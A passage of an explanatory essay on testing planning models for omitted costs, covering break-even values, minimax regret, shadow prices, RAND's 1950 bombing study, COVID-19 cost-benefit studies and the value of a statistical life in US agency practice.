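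The reviewer may not need to run the solver many times. Each plan's total, S − wH, is a straight line when plotted against w, so a plan that is best at both ends of a range is also best everywhere in between. As w rises, the harm in the best plan never increases. Both rules also hold for nonlinear models, provided the solver finds the true best plan each time.

Government guidance recommends similar tests under other names. The Green Book, the UK Treasury's guide to appraising public spending, uses the term *switching value* for the value an uncertain input must reach before a different option becomes the best choice. Circular A-4, the US Office of Management and Budget's guide to regulatory analysis, recommends a *threshold analysis* when an agency cannot put a number on an important cost or benefit. That advice is in the circular's 2003 version. The Office replaced it in November 2023,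 but a January 2025 executive order directed the Office to reinstate the 2003 version.

### Regret across a range

Suppose officials agree only that the omitted cost lies between 0.5 and 3 death-equivalents per zone, or $500 to $3,000 per resident. The best plan is then five zones at the low end and two at the high end. To choose between them, the reviewer can calculate each plan's regret, which is how far it falls short of the best plan at each of several possible costs.

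If the cost is 0.5 per zone, for example, emptying three zones avoids 17.5 deaths at a cost of 1.5, a net gain of 16. Emptying five avoids 19.375 deaths at a cost of 2.5, a net gain of 16.875. The three-zone plan therefore has a regret of 0.875.

| Zones emptied | Regret if the cost is 0.5 | Regret if it is 1.5 | Regret if it is 3 | Worst regret in the range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.375 | 4.5 | 2.0 | 7.375 |
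| 2 | 2.875 | 1.0 | 0 | 2.875 |
| 3 | 0.875 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.875 |
| 4 | 0.125 | 0.25 | 2.25 | 2.25 |
| 5 | 0 | 1.125 | 4.625 | 4.625 |
| 10 | 1.9 | 8.0 | 19.0 | 19.0 |

The *minimax regret* rule picks the plan whose worst regret is smallest, which here is the three-zone plan. When the cost enters the objective as wH, a plan's regret is always highest at one end of the range, so only the two ends need checking.

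Minimax regret doesn't require probabilities, which helps when nobody can justify a particular set of them. But it also doesn't take into account what officials know about which costs are likely. If they thought there was a 90% chance that the cost was 0.5 and a 10% chance that it was 3, the expected cost would be 0.75, and emptying four zones would be best on average.

### One cost at a time or several together

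The cost per zone in the flood example combines the harm done by the move, earlier set at 0.5, with money valued at 1 death-equivalent. Suppose the harm could range from 0.3 to 1.4 and the money from 0.8 to 1.9.

If the reviewer varies only the harm or only the money, the total runs from 1.3 to 2.4, and three zones is the best plan throughout. Varying both together can change the plan. The best plan is four zones if both costs are low, with a total of 1.1, and two zones if both are high, with a total of 3.3. A reviewer who varied only one cost at a time might wrongly conclude that neither uncertainty matters.

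Both costs may well be high in the same zones. A zone with many frail residents needs more ambulances, which are expensive, and more of its residents are likely to die during the move.

Testing every combination quickly becomes impractical, because ten uncertain costs with five possible values each give almost 9.8 million combinations. Analysts can instead draw combinations at random and count how often each plan is best, but they then have to decide how likely each value is and which costs tend to rise together.

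### Why solver reports miss omitted terms

Software for linear models usually reports the value of loosening a constraint and how far each number in the objective could move before the plan changed. This sensitivity report covers only numbers already in the model.

In the invented town, the planner maximises 10x + 4y, where x is the number of people leaving town and y is the number going to refuges, both in tens of thousands. A sensitivity report would show that the coefficient of x could fall from 10 to 8 before the plan changed. This drop of 2 equals the break-even value for the omitted harm of leaving, but only because that harm is proportional to x. The harm does not appear in the report, so a reader would have to know about it already to interpret the drop that way.

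The report often contains no such figure. For example, a model that counts vehicles has no number for patients who die on the way, and a model that plans from scratch has no number for the cost of switching from yesterday's plan. No single change to the 10 can represent a harm that rises with the square of x.

The standard ranges also apply only when one number changes. In the town, the value of a refuge place could rise from 4 to almost 5 without changing the plan. But the model might omit both 1.5 of harm per unit of x and 0.5 of benefit per unit of y, perhaps because people in refuges stay close to their own doctors. Either correction alone is within its range and leaves the plan unchanged. Together they change the objective to 8.5x + 4.5y, and the best plan switches from sending 80,000 people out of town to sending 60,000 out and 40,000 to refuges.

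Royset (2021), in *Good and Bad Optimization Models*, similarly criticizes how courses teach sensitivity analysis. The standard treatment covers linear models and typically considers only changes to the constraints' limits, although many other assumptions could be wrong.

### Models whose answers jump

Royset recommends studying a family of problems together, using a function called a *Rockafellian*. Let φ(x) be the cost of plan x, with an infinite cost for any plan that breaks a constraint. A Rockafellian f(u, x) adds adjustable assumptions, u, and equals φ(x) when u has its original value, ū. Other values of u give slightly different planning problems. The test for an omitted cost has this form, with w as the adjustable assumption and zero as its original value.

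In a good model, the lowest cost and the best plan approach those of the original problem as u approaches ū. One of Royset's examples fails this test. The task is to minimise x² + 1 subject to (x − 2)(x − 4) + u ≤ 0, where u is originally 1. Only x = 3 satisfies the constraint, so the lowest cost is 10. If u is 0.99, the best x is 2.9 and the cost is about 9.4. If u is 1.01, no value of x satisfies the constraint, so there is no plan.

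A strict rule could do the same to an evacuation. Suppose everyone in the invented town has to move and the buses have ten units of time. The only possible plan sends all 100,000 people to refuges, which uses all ten. If the buses have only 9.9 units, no plan satisfies the rule, even though the buses could still move 99,000 people.

This kind of jump is worse than the one at a break-even value, where the old and new plans are almost equally good. In Royset's example, a tiny error leaves the planner with nothing to recommend.

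Royset therefore often prefers penalties to strict constraints. For example, a US Navy model for resupplying ships at sea allows a battle group's stock of fuel or food to fall below zero on paper, at a steep penalty. But the penalty has to be large enough, as the earlier chemical-tank example showed. A designer who replaces a safety rule with a penalty should check whether the recommended plan crosses the old limit.

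### A jump in the best lockdown

Some models jump between very different plans even when no strict rule causes the jump. *Cost/benefit analysis of Covid-19 pandemic suppression using an SEIR model* (Maciejowski, Rowthorn and colleagues, 2021) models two years of British policy from January 2021. Its planner can change the strictness of restrictions every five days, and it minimises the sum of economic costs and a fixed price for each COVID-19 death.

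In the version without vaccines or contact tracing, raising that price from £850,000 to £870,000 cuts deaths under the recommended plan from 272,000 to 41,000. The economic cost rises from £1,857 to £4,541 per person, and the plan, which previously had no full lockdown, now includes one of nearly 100 days.

Unlike in the invented town, a curved cost does not prevent the jump here. The daily cost of restrictions rises with the cube of their strictness, but the spread of infection is also nonlinear, so the curve of lowest possible economic cost against number of deaths has a dent. A planner with a fixed price per death never chooses a plan inside the dent, so at some price its choice jumps from one side to the other. Vaccination shrinks or removes the dent.

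The paper's totals suggest that the switch to the long lockdown should come at a lower price per death. When the price of a death rises, no plan becomes cheaper, so the lowest total cost cannot fall. Yet the reported total drops from about £5,316 per person at £850,000 to £5,077 at £870,000. At £850,000, the long lockdown would have cost about £5,065, less than the plan the solver returned. The two plans cost the same at roughly £780,000 per death.

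The solver had probably stopped at a plan that was better than similar plans but not the best overall, which can happen in nonlinear problems. The dent may still cause a jump, but the figures for deaths and costs on either side of it could be different. Anyone who solves a problem for a range of prices can make the same check by looking for a total cost that falls as the price rises.

The model also leaves out deaths caused by diverting medical care to COVID-19 patients, and everything that happens after day 730. In most of the simulations, the planner relaxes restrictions shortly before day 730, because the model doesn't count infections after that date. Running the model for longer would test how much the cutoff affects the plan.

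### When better information is worth its price

Knowing the cost more precisely helps only if it could change the plan. In the flood, the best plan for every cost between 0.5 and 3 includes zones 1 and 2 and leaves out zones 6 to 10. Officials can start emptying the first two zones immediately while somebody investigates the cost of emptying zones 3, 4 and 5.

Suppose officials think costs of 0.5, 1.5 and 3 are equally likely. The three-zone plan is then the best on average, with an expected regret of about 0.46 death-equivalents. Perfect information about the cost could save at most that much on average, so at $10 million per statistical life, officials should pay no more than about $4.6 million for it.

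Imperfect information can be worth almost as much. A survey that showed only whether the cost was 3 or lower would let officials choose two zones if it was 3 and four zones if it was lower. That would cut the expected regret to 0.125, so the survey would be worth about $3.3 million.

In a disaster, the main drawback of gathering information may be delay. If waiting for the survey caused even half an expected death, the survey would do more harm than good.

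Including a rough estimate of the missing cost helps far more here than refining that estimate. With the same three possible costs, the original ten-zone plan has an expected regret of about 9.6. Switching to three zones removes roughly 95% of that regret, and perfect information about the cost could remove only the rest.

### Pandemic restrictions with and without a cost

Cost-benefit studies of COVID-19 restrictions show how the choice of costs can change the conclusion. *Association of Simulated COVID-19 Policy Responses for Social Restrictions and Lockdowns* (Blakely, Thompson and colleagues, 2021) simulated four policies for the Australian state of Victoria over the year from September 2020. Under aggressive elimination, the state locks down quickly to end local transmission. Moderate elimination has the same goal, but the state locks down later and reopens earlier. The target is 1 to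 5 daily cases per million people under tight suppression, and 5 to 25 under loose suppression.

The researchers ran each policy 100 times with random variation in the inputs. They measured health in health-adjusted life-years, which count years of life but give less weight to years in poor health. When they counted only health and health spending, aggressive elimination was best in 64% of simulations and moderate elimination in 35%, if a healthy year was valued at more than $15,000. When they also counted lost GDP, moderate elimination was best in about half and aggressive elimination in about a quarter.

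At the median, moderate elimination loses 21 more healthy years than aggressive elimination but saves $5.2 billion in GDP. On those figures, aggressive elimination would be the better choice only if a healthy year were worth more than about $250 million. Blakely and colleagues used $55,000 as Australia's usual threshold. The difference in GDP is very uncertain, however, with a 90% range from $18.6 billion in favour of moderate elimination to $11 billion in favour of aggressive elimination.

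Adding the economic cost did not favour looser rules in general. The suppression policies had slightly higher median GDP losses than aggressive elimination, because they also needed frequent lockdowns to keep cases within their targets.

The Victorian results also show that changing one assumption at a time can mislead. If the policy lasts 6 months instead of 12, perhaps because a vaccine arrives early, elimination remains best on health costs alone. It also remains best over 12 months with lost GDP included. But if the policy lasts 6 months and lost GDP is included, loose suppression is best. These extra tests used a single run with median infection numbers, so they do not show how often loose suppression would be best.

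*Reducing the basic reproduction number of COVID-19* reports an even clearer reversal for Britain. If the model assumes unlimited hospital capacity, a lockdown of any length costs more than it saves. If capacity is limited, the average net benefit is positive for any lockdown ending between November 2020 and October 2021. A planner that ignored the harm from full hospitals would reject lockdowns that have a net benefit once that harm is included. But even with unlimited capacity, a lockdown lasting until April 2021 would cost no more than it saved if it reduced GDP by less than about 8%.

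Some studies publish the break-even value because they lack a good estimate of the cost. For Western Australia, *A benefit–cost analysis of different response scenarios to COVID‐19* expresses the benefits of each policy as a share of the state's annual output. Suppression is worthwhile if it costs less than 3.5% of output, or $9.2 billion, and a herd-immunity policy if it costs less than 1.6%, or $4.3 billion. These figures show whether each policy pays for itself, but not which one is better. If both benefits are measured from the same starting point, suppression is better if it costs less than $4.9 billion more than herd immunity.

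*Estimating the monetary value of the deaths prevented* (2020) values the deaths avoided by Britain's switch to suppression at £100 billion, or about 5% of GDP. It assumes that those saved would have lived another eight years on average. It lists costs of suppression, including loneliness, domestic violence and missed medical care, but does not estimate them. A reader can ask whether all those costs together could plausibly exceed £100 billion.

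Missing benefits need the same test. Colmer (2020), in *What is the meaning of (statistical) life?*, argues that estimates of the benefits of COVID-19 measures are probably too low, though how much too low is very uncertain.

The actions available to a planner can affect the plan as much as the costs do. Irons and Raftery (2025), in *Optimal pandemic control strategies and cost-effectiveness of COVID-19 non-pharmaceutical interventions*, estimate that American school closures in 2020 will reduce future GDP by at least $2 trillion because pupils learned less. Many earlier studies of the cost of closures counted only the lost work of school staff and parents. Irons and Raftery find that the closures reduced transmission, but a combination of masks, testing, contact tracing, social distancing and workplace closures could have kept deaths as low or lower with schools open.

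They warn that a model with only one type of restriction may wrongly show that restriction to be worthwhile, because the model implicitly excludes any alternative. A planner that could only open or close schools could not have found their combined policy, even if its objective had included the learning loss.

### Policies for different priorities

A planner can also calculate policies for several sets of priorities instead of varying one price. Chen and Zilka (2025) trained a single neural network to do this in *Learning Pareto-Optimal Pandemic Intervention Policies with MORL*. Their program keeps separate scores for infections, deaths and economic impact, and takes the user's priorities as an input. It sets the strength of closures, quarantine and vaccination on scales from 0 to 10 in a simulated 50-day outbreak.

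When the user asks for a balance, the program applies moderate measures throughout, with strengths below 3. When the priority is to stop infections, it imposes strict measures early and relaxes them as cases fall. When the priority is the economy, it removes every measure, and infections and deaths become several times higher.

Part of that last result comes from how Chen and Zilka define economic impact:

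closure strength + 5 × quarantine strength × (infected people / susceptible people)

This formula has no term for work lost because people are ill or have died, so with no closures and no quarantine, the economic impact is zero however far the disease spreads. The program's recommendation therefore does not show that an uncontrolled outbreak would be best for a real economy. Chen and Zilka say they did not calibrate the economic cost to real costs and used it mostly to compare strategies.

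The formula assigns no cost to vaccination, yet the program stops vaccinating too when the economy has priority. Continuing to vaccinate would leave the economic score unchanged and should reduce infections, so the policy without vaccination does not belong on the trade-off curve, which contains only plans where no goal can be improved without worsening another. Even a planner that offers a range of policies can leave out better ones, and all the policies it offers may share the same missing cost.

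### The range is also a guess

These tests require someone to choose a range for the missing cost. If nobody has measured that cost, the claim that it lies between 0.5 and 3 may be no better founded than a single number.

Published planners have this problem. *On a Reinforcement Learning Methodology for Epidemic Control, with application to COVID-19* (Iannucci, Barmpounakis and colleagues, 2025) set the cost of restrictions in England using simulated experiments and advice from epidemiologists. Its planner was tested with several cost settings and put less strain on intensive care than the government's actual policy. But epidemiologists have no special knowledge of what a closed school or shop costs. *Optimizing non-pharmaceutical intervention strategies against COVID-19 using artificial intelligence* reports that evidence on social costs was much scarcer than evidence on economic costs.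 The researchers used theory to rank the restrictions by social cost, but could not justify the numbers as firmly.

Even well-studied values vary widely. *Welfare economics of managing an epidemic* compares three values for a statistical life, which range from 30 to 240 years of an average person's consumption. An analyst who used only one of the three sources would not know how much the values vary.

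Break-even values avoid some of this difficulty because the analyst can calculate them without choosing a range. Officials then only have to judge whether the true cost is above or below the break-even value. If that value is $20 per resident for an evacuation, for example, they don't need to know whether the true cost is $800 or $2,000.

When the decision does depend on the range, the reviewer can test other ranges. With a low end of 0.5, three zones has the smallest worst regret for any high end between about 2.1 and 5.2, so officials who disagree about whether the cost could reach 3 or 5 can still agree on the plan. The choice is more sensitive to the low end. If the range runs from 0 to 3, four zones has a slightly smaller worst regret than three, at 2.25 compared with 2.48.

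Whoever chooses the range can skew it to favour a particular plan. Officials should write down their ranges, with reasons, before anyone calculates the break-even values. They should involve people who would bear the cost in choosing the ranges, because those people may know of expenses that the planner's owners have never seen.

Widening the range does not help if the cost has the wrong form. In the invented town, suppose the true harm of leaving is x², but the reviewer tests a harm of cx. The best plan is to send out 30,000 people, but as c rises, the planner jumps from one corner to another and never recommends that plan, apart from ties at the break-even values. The reviewer should also run the test with a cost that rises faster as the action grows, especially if roads, shelters or hospitals could fill up.

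## Pricing a missing cost or showing the trade-off

Once a reviewer knows that a missing cost would change the plan, somebody has to decide how the planner should handle it. The planner can give the cost a price, show decision-makers how much of it each plan incurs, or keep it below a fixed limit. Economists began arguing over these choices after a 1950 military study gave no weight to aircrews' lives.

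### The bombing study of 1950

RAND began in 1946 as a small research group inside the Douglas Aircraft Company, funded by the US Air Force, and became independent in 1948. RAND's first big chance to show what its methods could do came after the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in 1949, when the Air Force asked it to design a first strike (Banzhaf, 2013, *The Cold-War Origins of the Value of Statistical Life (VSL)*).

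Edwin Paxson's team looked for the mix of bombs and bombers that would do the most damage with a fixed budget and a fixed stock of fissile material, the explosive core of an atomic bomb. They compared more than 400,000 configurations using hundreds of equations, and simulated a duel each time bombers met defenders. The best plan sent large numbers of cheap, vulnerable propeller planes. Many were decoys without nuclear weapons, meant to overwhelm the Soviet defences so that enough bombers would get through despite high losses.

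The Air Force was furious, partly because the study's objective gave no weight to aircrews' lives and many senior officers were former pilots. The officers also wanted the newer turbojet bombers, which the study had rejected, but they could identify the crews' lives as the missing cost.

Paxson's team had considered the crews, since one of their three alternative models minimised lives lost per unit of damage. They could therefore estimate deaths, but had no rate for converting them into money or damage in the main model. Minimising deaths alone would have had the opposite fault of ignoring money.

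Putting a price on lives would not have fixed the study's other faults. It assumed a single strike, so crews that came home had no value for later missions. It also assumed that all the bombers would be based in North America, although the Air Force planned to refuel at bases abroad. The simulated duels predicted that 60% of planes would be shot down, while experience in the Second World War suggested about 2%.

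RAND quickly produced a narrower follow-up that compared types of bomber and accepted the Air Force's own attack plan. It also cut the proposal for its next big study, on air defence, from about 100 pages to 16. Edward Barlow, who led that study, warned in the proposal that analysts tend to leave out whatever they can't yet measure.

### A needless limit on fissile material

In a June 1950 memo, RAND economist Jack Hirshleifer blamed the result on leaving out a price for crews and treating the stock of fissile material as fixed. A fixed stock makes sense for a plan that starts next month, but over several years money can buy more material. The study's plan had plenty of money but a fixed number of bombs, so the surplus went to planes whose main use was to be shot down.

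In an invented example, a plane and a bomb each cost one unit, each plane carries at most one bomb, and the budget is 500 units. The defences shoot down 80 planes at random. If there is material for only 100 bombs, the planner buys 400 planes and uses the 300 without bombs as decoys. On average, 80 bombs arrive. If the planner can also buy material, it buys 250 planes and 250 bombs, uses no decoys, and 170 bombs arrive.

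Removing the limit gets rid of the decoys, but the defences still shoot down 80 planes, and the objective still doesn't count the loss of their crews. If the objective counted that loss but the limit stayed, the planner could spend its surplus only on planes or safety. A reviewer who finds one fault in an extreme plan should therefore check for others.

### The criterion problem

A company can maximise profit because its sales and its inputs have prices in the same currency. Hirshleifer pointed out that a bombing plan has no such prices for damage to the enemy or for crews. People at RAND came to call this the *criterion problem*, the problem of how to write an objective when some of what matters is hard to measure or has no price.

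Hirshleifer thought planners could infer the dollar value they place on a life from their own choices. Training a man's replacement might cost $10,000, but the Air Force might prefer to lose $15,000 of equipment if that saved him. The most it would give up to save him is the value it places on his life. Hirshleifer admitted that this sounded "cold-blooded", but he thought planners could not avoid comparing lives and dollars.

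Hitch and McKean (1960), in *The Economics of Defense in the Nuclear Age*, were more doubtful. According to Banzhaf, they considered taking a price for lives from past decisions, court awards, lost income or the cost of saving lives by other means. They thought each might help with a particular problem but none gave a value that was valid in general. They preferred to calculate the trade-off curve and let decision-makers choose a point on it. To draw the curve, the analyst sets a maximum number of deaths, finds the cheapest plan that stays within it, and repeats this for other maximums.

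The invented ten-zone flood has such a curve. The table includes the $10 million cost of emptying each zone and subtracts the 0.5 deaths that each evacuation causes from the flood deaths avoided.

| Zones emptied | Cost | Net deaths avoided | Cost of each further death avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10 million | 9.5 | $1.1 million |
| 2 | $20 million | 14.0 | $2.2 million |
| 3 | $30 million | 16.0 | $5 million |
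| 4 | $40 million | 16.75 | $13.3 million |
| 5 | $50 million | 16.875 | $80 million |
| 6 | $60 million | 16.69 | None, because deaths rise |
| 10 | $100 million | 14.98 | None, because deaths rise |

Plans that empty six or more zones cost more and save fewer people than the five-zone plan, so they are not on the curve. Officials can reject the ten-zone plan without putting a price on a life. They cannot choose among the remaining plans from the curve alone.

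Alchian, Hirshleifer and four RAND colleagues had already answered this proposal in 1951. They agreed that the Air Force or the Joint Chiefs of Staff should choose among the efficient combinations, but noted that any choice "implies a definite exchange ratio between lives and dollars". Officials who empty three zones, for example, are willing to pay $5 million per death avoided but not $13.3 million. If designers knew the ratio early, they could build it into the plan instead of presenting a long list of combinations. Hitch was one of the six, so he argued both sides within a decade.

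Their reply is correct about the arithmetic, but an official may not have considered the price that a choice implies. For example, an official might choose three zones because that option is in the middle row of a short table. The analyst should print the implied price beside each plan so that the official can object to it.

### The price implied by a constraint

A designer who wants to avoid pricing deaths can set a limit on them instead. Let C(x) be the cost of plan x, D(x) the expected deaths and L the limit, and let V(L) be the lowest cost of any plan with D(x) ≤ L. The *shadow price* of the limit, λ, is the amount by which V falls when L rises by one death. If the trade-off curve has no dents, the cheapest plan within the limit also minimises

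C(x) + λD(x)

The planner therefore makes the same choice as it would if somebody had priced each death at λ.

In the ten-zone flood, about 20 people are expected to die if nobody moves. Suppose the planner may evacuate part of a zone, with costs and benefits proportional to the share evacuated. If officials allow at most 3.5 deaths, it evacuates three zones and most of the fourth. Relaxing the limit by 0.1 would save $1.33 million, so the shadow price is $13.3 million per death. If officials tighten the limit to 3.2, the planner has to start evacuating zone 5, and the shadow price rises to $80 million per death. No plan can meet a limit of 3, because evacuation itself causes deaths.

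Few officials would notice that changing 3.5 to 3.2 multiplies the price of a life by six. The shadow price is also zero when the limit does not affect the plan, so the planner has no reason to save more people than the limit requires. Unlike a fixed price, though, a limit can select a plan inside a dent like the one in the pandemic model described earlier.

Planners often receive constraints from someone who has already made a trade-off. In *Systems Analysis Versus Systems Design*, Wohlstetter (1958) describes how the Air Force wrote requirements for new bombers and contractors then treated those requirements as fixed. A requirement for a nuclear-powered bomber might limit the crew's radiation dose to 0.2 roentgens per hour. A lower limit would presumably require heavier shielding, which would shorten the bomber's range. Wohlstetter thinks analysts must sometimes look beyond a requirement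 to the purpose it serves.

Regulators deliberately set some limits without considering cost. In June 2026 a US appeals court upheld an annual limit of 9 micrograms of fine particles per cubic metre of air, down from 12 (AP, 2026). The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had asked the court to strike down its own rule, partly because the previous administration had not considered the cost to businesses. The judges replied that the Clean Air Act bases these standards on public health, according to *Appeals Court Rejects Trump EPA Bid to Abandon Biden Soot Pollution Rule* in the newsletter The Coffman Chronicle.

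Even this limit has an implied price. *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits*, a 2026 report by the American research institute Resources for the Future, quotes the EPA's 2024 announcement of the rule. The agency expected the rule to prevent up to 4,500 premature deaths and bring up to $46 billion in net health benefits in 2032, with as much as $77 of benefits for every $1 spent. Those figures imply a cost of about $0.6 billion, or roughly $130,000 per death avoided. This estimate uses the agency's most favourable figures and averages over the whole change from 12 to 9, so the shadow price at 9 is probably higher.

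### From the Air Force's price to the public's

Jack Carlson, a former fighter pilot, tried to find the price that Hirshleifer had described. In his 1963 Harvard dissertation, which the economist Thomas Schelling helped supervise, he worked out what Air Force decisions implied about the value of a pilot's life. Banzhaf reports the results.

| Decision | Who made it | Implied value of a life |
|---|---|---|
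| When to eject after part of the flight controls fails | Air Force | At least $270,000 |
| Whether to build an ejection capsule for the B-58 bomber | Air Force | At least $1.17 million to $9.0 million |
| Whether to fly for an extra $2,280 a year | Pilots | $491,000 to $983,000 |

The two Air Force values differ widely but do not conflict, because each is only a minimum. The range for the capsule comes from uncertainty about its final cost and about whether it would save one life a year or three. Carlson suspected that commanders who had been pilots valued pilots highly, and that the capsule also raised morale, so part of the price may have been for morale rather than for saving lives.

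Banzhaf, not Carlson, calculated the value in the last row, by dividing the extra pay by the added risk. He gives that risk as 0.00232 to 0.00464 percentage points, but his results are right only if those numbers are probabilities, or about 2 to 5 deaths a year per 1,000 pilots. Carlson described the pilots' choice only as accepting a risk for a sum of money, because a pilot who takes a job is not deciding how many pilots will die.

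Schelling connected the two in his 1968 essay *The Life You Save May Be Your Own*. He asked what reducing the chance of death was worth, and to whom, and answered that the value should come from "the people who may die". Hirshleifer and Carlson had mostly looked for the price a public body would pay, but Schelling looked for the price people would pay to protect themselves.

Schelling's approach also avoided a problem with the older "human capital" method, which valued a life by the person's earnings and so could value a retired person or an unpaid carer at zero.

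### Estimating the value of a statistical life

The value of a statistical life (VSL) is the amount people will pay for a small cut in their risk of death, divided by the size of the cut:

VSL = payment / reduction in risk

Suppose 100,000 people would pay an average of $142 each to reduce their chance of dying this year by 1 in 100,000. Together they would pay $14.2 million, and one fewer of them would be expected to die, so the value of a statistical life (VSL) is $14.2 million. The VSL is based on what people would pay for small reductions in risk, not on what anyone would accept in exchange for their own life.

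A Resources for the Future article on the EPA's value of a statistical life (VSL) describes the two main ways to estimate it. One uses people's real choices. If a job carries an extra 1 in 10,000 risk of death a year and pays $1,000 more than an otherwise identical job, a worker's choice to take it implies a VSL of $10 million. Real jobs also differ in skill, comfort and location, so researchers have to separate the effect of risk on pay from the effects of other differences. Wage studies also leave out retired people, and many older studies left out women. Researchers can use prices of cars, homes or medical care instead, but these have similar problems.

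The other way is to ask people in a survey what they would pay for a specific cut in risk. A survey can include pensioners and can describe the risk in question, such as drowning. But the payments are hypothetical, and people find it hard to imagine the difference between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000.

### Values in use in 2026

Since March 2026, a table accompanying the US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) has set that value at $14.2 million for analyses in 2025 dollars, up from $9.1 million for 2012. The increase reflects only higher prices and incomes, since the department has kept the method it adopted in 2013.

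The EPA's standard value of a statistical life is $7.4 million in 2006 dollars, which the agency adjusts for inflation and income growth before using it. According to the Resources for the Future article, the figure comes from a review of 22 studies in a 1992 book, and the agency has not updated it with new research since 1997.

In the ten-zone flood, the plan depends on which year's Department of Transportation value the planner uses. Emptying zone 4 costs $13.3 million per death avoided, so a planner using the 2025 value empties it, while one using the 2023 value of $13.2 million stops at three zones. But at the 2025 value, the four-zone plan is better by only about $0.65 million, so neither choice is a serious mistake.

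### The EPA's unpriced benefits

The EPA has stopped pricing avoided deaths in at least some air-pollution rules. In its analysis of new limits on nitrogen oxides from gas turbines, EPA (2026) announced that it would no longer put a money value on the benefits of reducing fine particles and ozone, though it would still report emissions. The agency had estimated health benefits of up to $670 million for the 2024 proposal of the same rule, according to E&E News' *EPA drops consideration of life-saving impacts from air pollution rule*.

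The EPA also priced the savings to industry but not the effects on health when it repealed its 2024 mercury standards for power plants (*The EPA’s MATS Repeal May Signal a Broader Shift on Ancillary Benefits*, National Law Review, 2026). The repeal is now being challenged in court.

The EPA cites uncertainty, arguing that its earlier estimates gave the public a false sense of precision, especially when it multiplied tons of pollution by an average benefit per ton. That criticism has some merit, because a ton released upwind of a city harms more people than a ton released in a desert. Resources for the Future replies that the agency had published ranges and sensitivity tests for decades, and that it still prices the costs to industry although those are uncertain too. This reply is stronger, because an agency that is uncertain about a benefit should report a range instead of counting the benefit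 as zero.

The turbine analysis puts the rule's net savings, at a 3% discount rate, at $34 million if companies build two large, efficient turbines every five years under a looser limit, and $87 million if they build four. The agency's yearly figures add up to a cut of about 765 tons of nitrogen oxides by 2032 with two turbines, but an increase of about 220 tons with four. Ranking the two cases by net savings, which don't include a price for these emissions, would therefore favor the one with higher emissions.

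The savings also cover 30 years of fuel, while the emissions table stops in 2032. In the case with fewer turbines, the turbines built in any one year save about $10.4 million over their lifetime and emit 47 more tons of nitrogen oxides a year than less efficient turbines would. If annual emissions stay constant and savings and emissions are both discounted at 3%, the looser limit is worthwhile only if each ton does less than about $11,000 of harm. The EPA could have published this break-even value without claiming to know the harm precisely.

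### Income, age and consent

How much people will pay for safety depends on their wealth. Suppose residents of a rich district would each pay $200 to cut their risk of death by 1 in 100,000, and residents of a poor district would each pay $50. The value of a statistical life (VSL) would then be $20 million in the rich district and $5 million in the poor one. A planner that used both values would send buses to the rich district first, even if people in the poor one faced three times the risk.

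Agencies avoid this by using one average VSL for everybody. That works well if the government pays for the buses. If poor households have to pay, they could be charged $142 for a reduction in risk that they value at $50, and would reasonably prefer to keep the money. A single VSL also doesn't change how the objective counts lost money, so $100 of lost pay counts the same for a cleaner as for a surgeon. The designer can give more weight to poor people's losses, but should show how much this changes the plan.

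Some object that a single value of a statistical life (VSL) treats the death of an 85-year-old like that of a child. In 2003 the EPA tried using a lower value for older people, on the grounds that they had fewer years left. It dropped the idea after a public outcry over this "senior death discount". In 2024 the US Consumer Product Safety Commission valued children at twice the adult rate. It returned to a single value in February 2026, citing legal and fairness problems, according to a summary by PolicyRisk (2026).

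Counting years of life instead of deaths automatically gives more weight to saving younger people. Suppose one boat can save either a person of 30 with 50 years to live or two people of 80 with 8 years each. Counting deaths favours the older pair, but counting years favours the younger person, because 50 years is more than the pair's combined 16. Research on what people will pay does not settle which measure to use, since estimates of the value of a statistical life often rise and then fall with age instead of falling steadily. A designer should run the planner both ways and ask accountable officials to choose if the plans differ. Using the same value for every life is the safer default, because two agencies have found that the public or the law would not support anything else.

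Lack of consent is the hardest objection to answer. A worker who takes a dangerous job for more pay has agreed to the risk, while someone a planner leaves on a flood plain has not. Schelling replied that public decisions impose risks anyway, so the people at risk should at least influence how much those risks count. But averaging the values they place on those risks gives no individual a veto and does not mean anyone has agreed.

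A VSL is also valid only for small risks. Someone who would pay $142 to avoid a 1 in 100,000 risk of death would not accept an even chance of death for $7.1 million, the price the same formula gives. A VSL would therefore have been a poor basis for deciding whether to send bomber crews on missions that most of them would not survive.

Some critics reject any price on life. Banzhaf cites the sociologist Marion Fourcade, who argues that economists are only one voice in a political debate and that the public may refuse such prices as demeaning. The economist Kip Viscusi replies that pricing health ensures it is considered in decisions that would otherwise leave it out. He began his career criticising studies of American dams that favoured construction partly because they omitted damage to nature. Fourcade is right that the public may refuse a price, but if the planner then sums only the priced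 costs, it treats lives as worth nothing. Those who refuse a price therefore need either a curve showing the trade-off between lives and other costs or a limit on deaths.

### Choosing a method for an emergency

A price is most useful when the planner has to make many similar decisions quickly. If the planner reruns every hour, officials cannot study a new curve each time. A common price also keeps separate decisions consistent. Suppose two districts on different rivers each face the ten-zone flood, and one empties four zones while the other empties two. Together they spend $60 million and avoid 30.75 deaths. If each emptied three zones, they would avoid 32 deaths for the same money.

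Putting a price on deaths also lets the plan change with the forecast. If the expected flood deaths in every zone double, a planner that prices a life at $10 million empties four zones instead of three. A planner with a $30 million budget limit still empties three. If the limit is 3.5 expected deaths, no plan meets it, because even the safest now results in about 3.6.

A curve suits a single large decision with two or three goals, when an accountable person has enough time to think. It is also a good way to set the price beforehand. Officials can choose points on several curves in an exercise before the flood season, and the designer can work out which prices fit all their choices. This is close to what Alchian and colleagues proposed.

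The officials' choices may not fit any single price per death avoided. If they empty two zones in one exercise and four in another, the first choice implies a price of at most $5 million and the second a price of at least $13.3 million. The officials may be inconsistent, or they may know of something the curves omit, such as a hospital in one of the towns. The designer should ask them why the choices differ before averaging the two prices.

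A constraint suits harm that no gain elsewhere would justify. Officials could limit the risk to any rescue crew or patient during a move, and put a price on the small risks that remain. They should test whether any plan could still meet the limit under a worse forecast, and agree in advance who may relax it if none can. In 1950 the Air Force could have set the lowest chance of survival it would accept for a crew, and RAND could have reported how much that limit would reduce the damage to the enemy.

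## Modelling damage and hardship in disaster plans

A single price per unit, such as a day without water or a metre of flooding, works only if every unit does the same harm, which is rarely true in a disaster. A third day without water is worse than the first, while the second metre of flood water in a house usually does less damage than the first. A planner therefore needs a *damage function*, a formula that turns physical events like these into costs, and the shape of that formula can determine which plan the planner chooses.

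### Two villages and one truck

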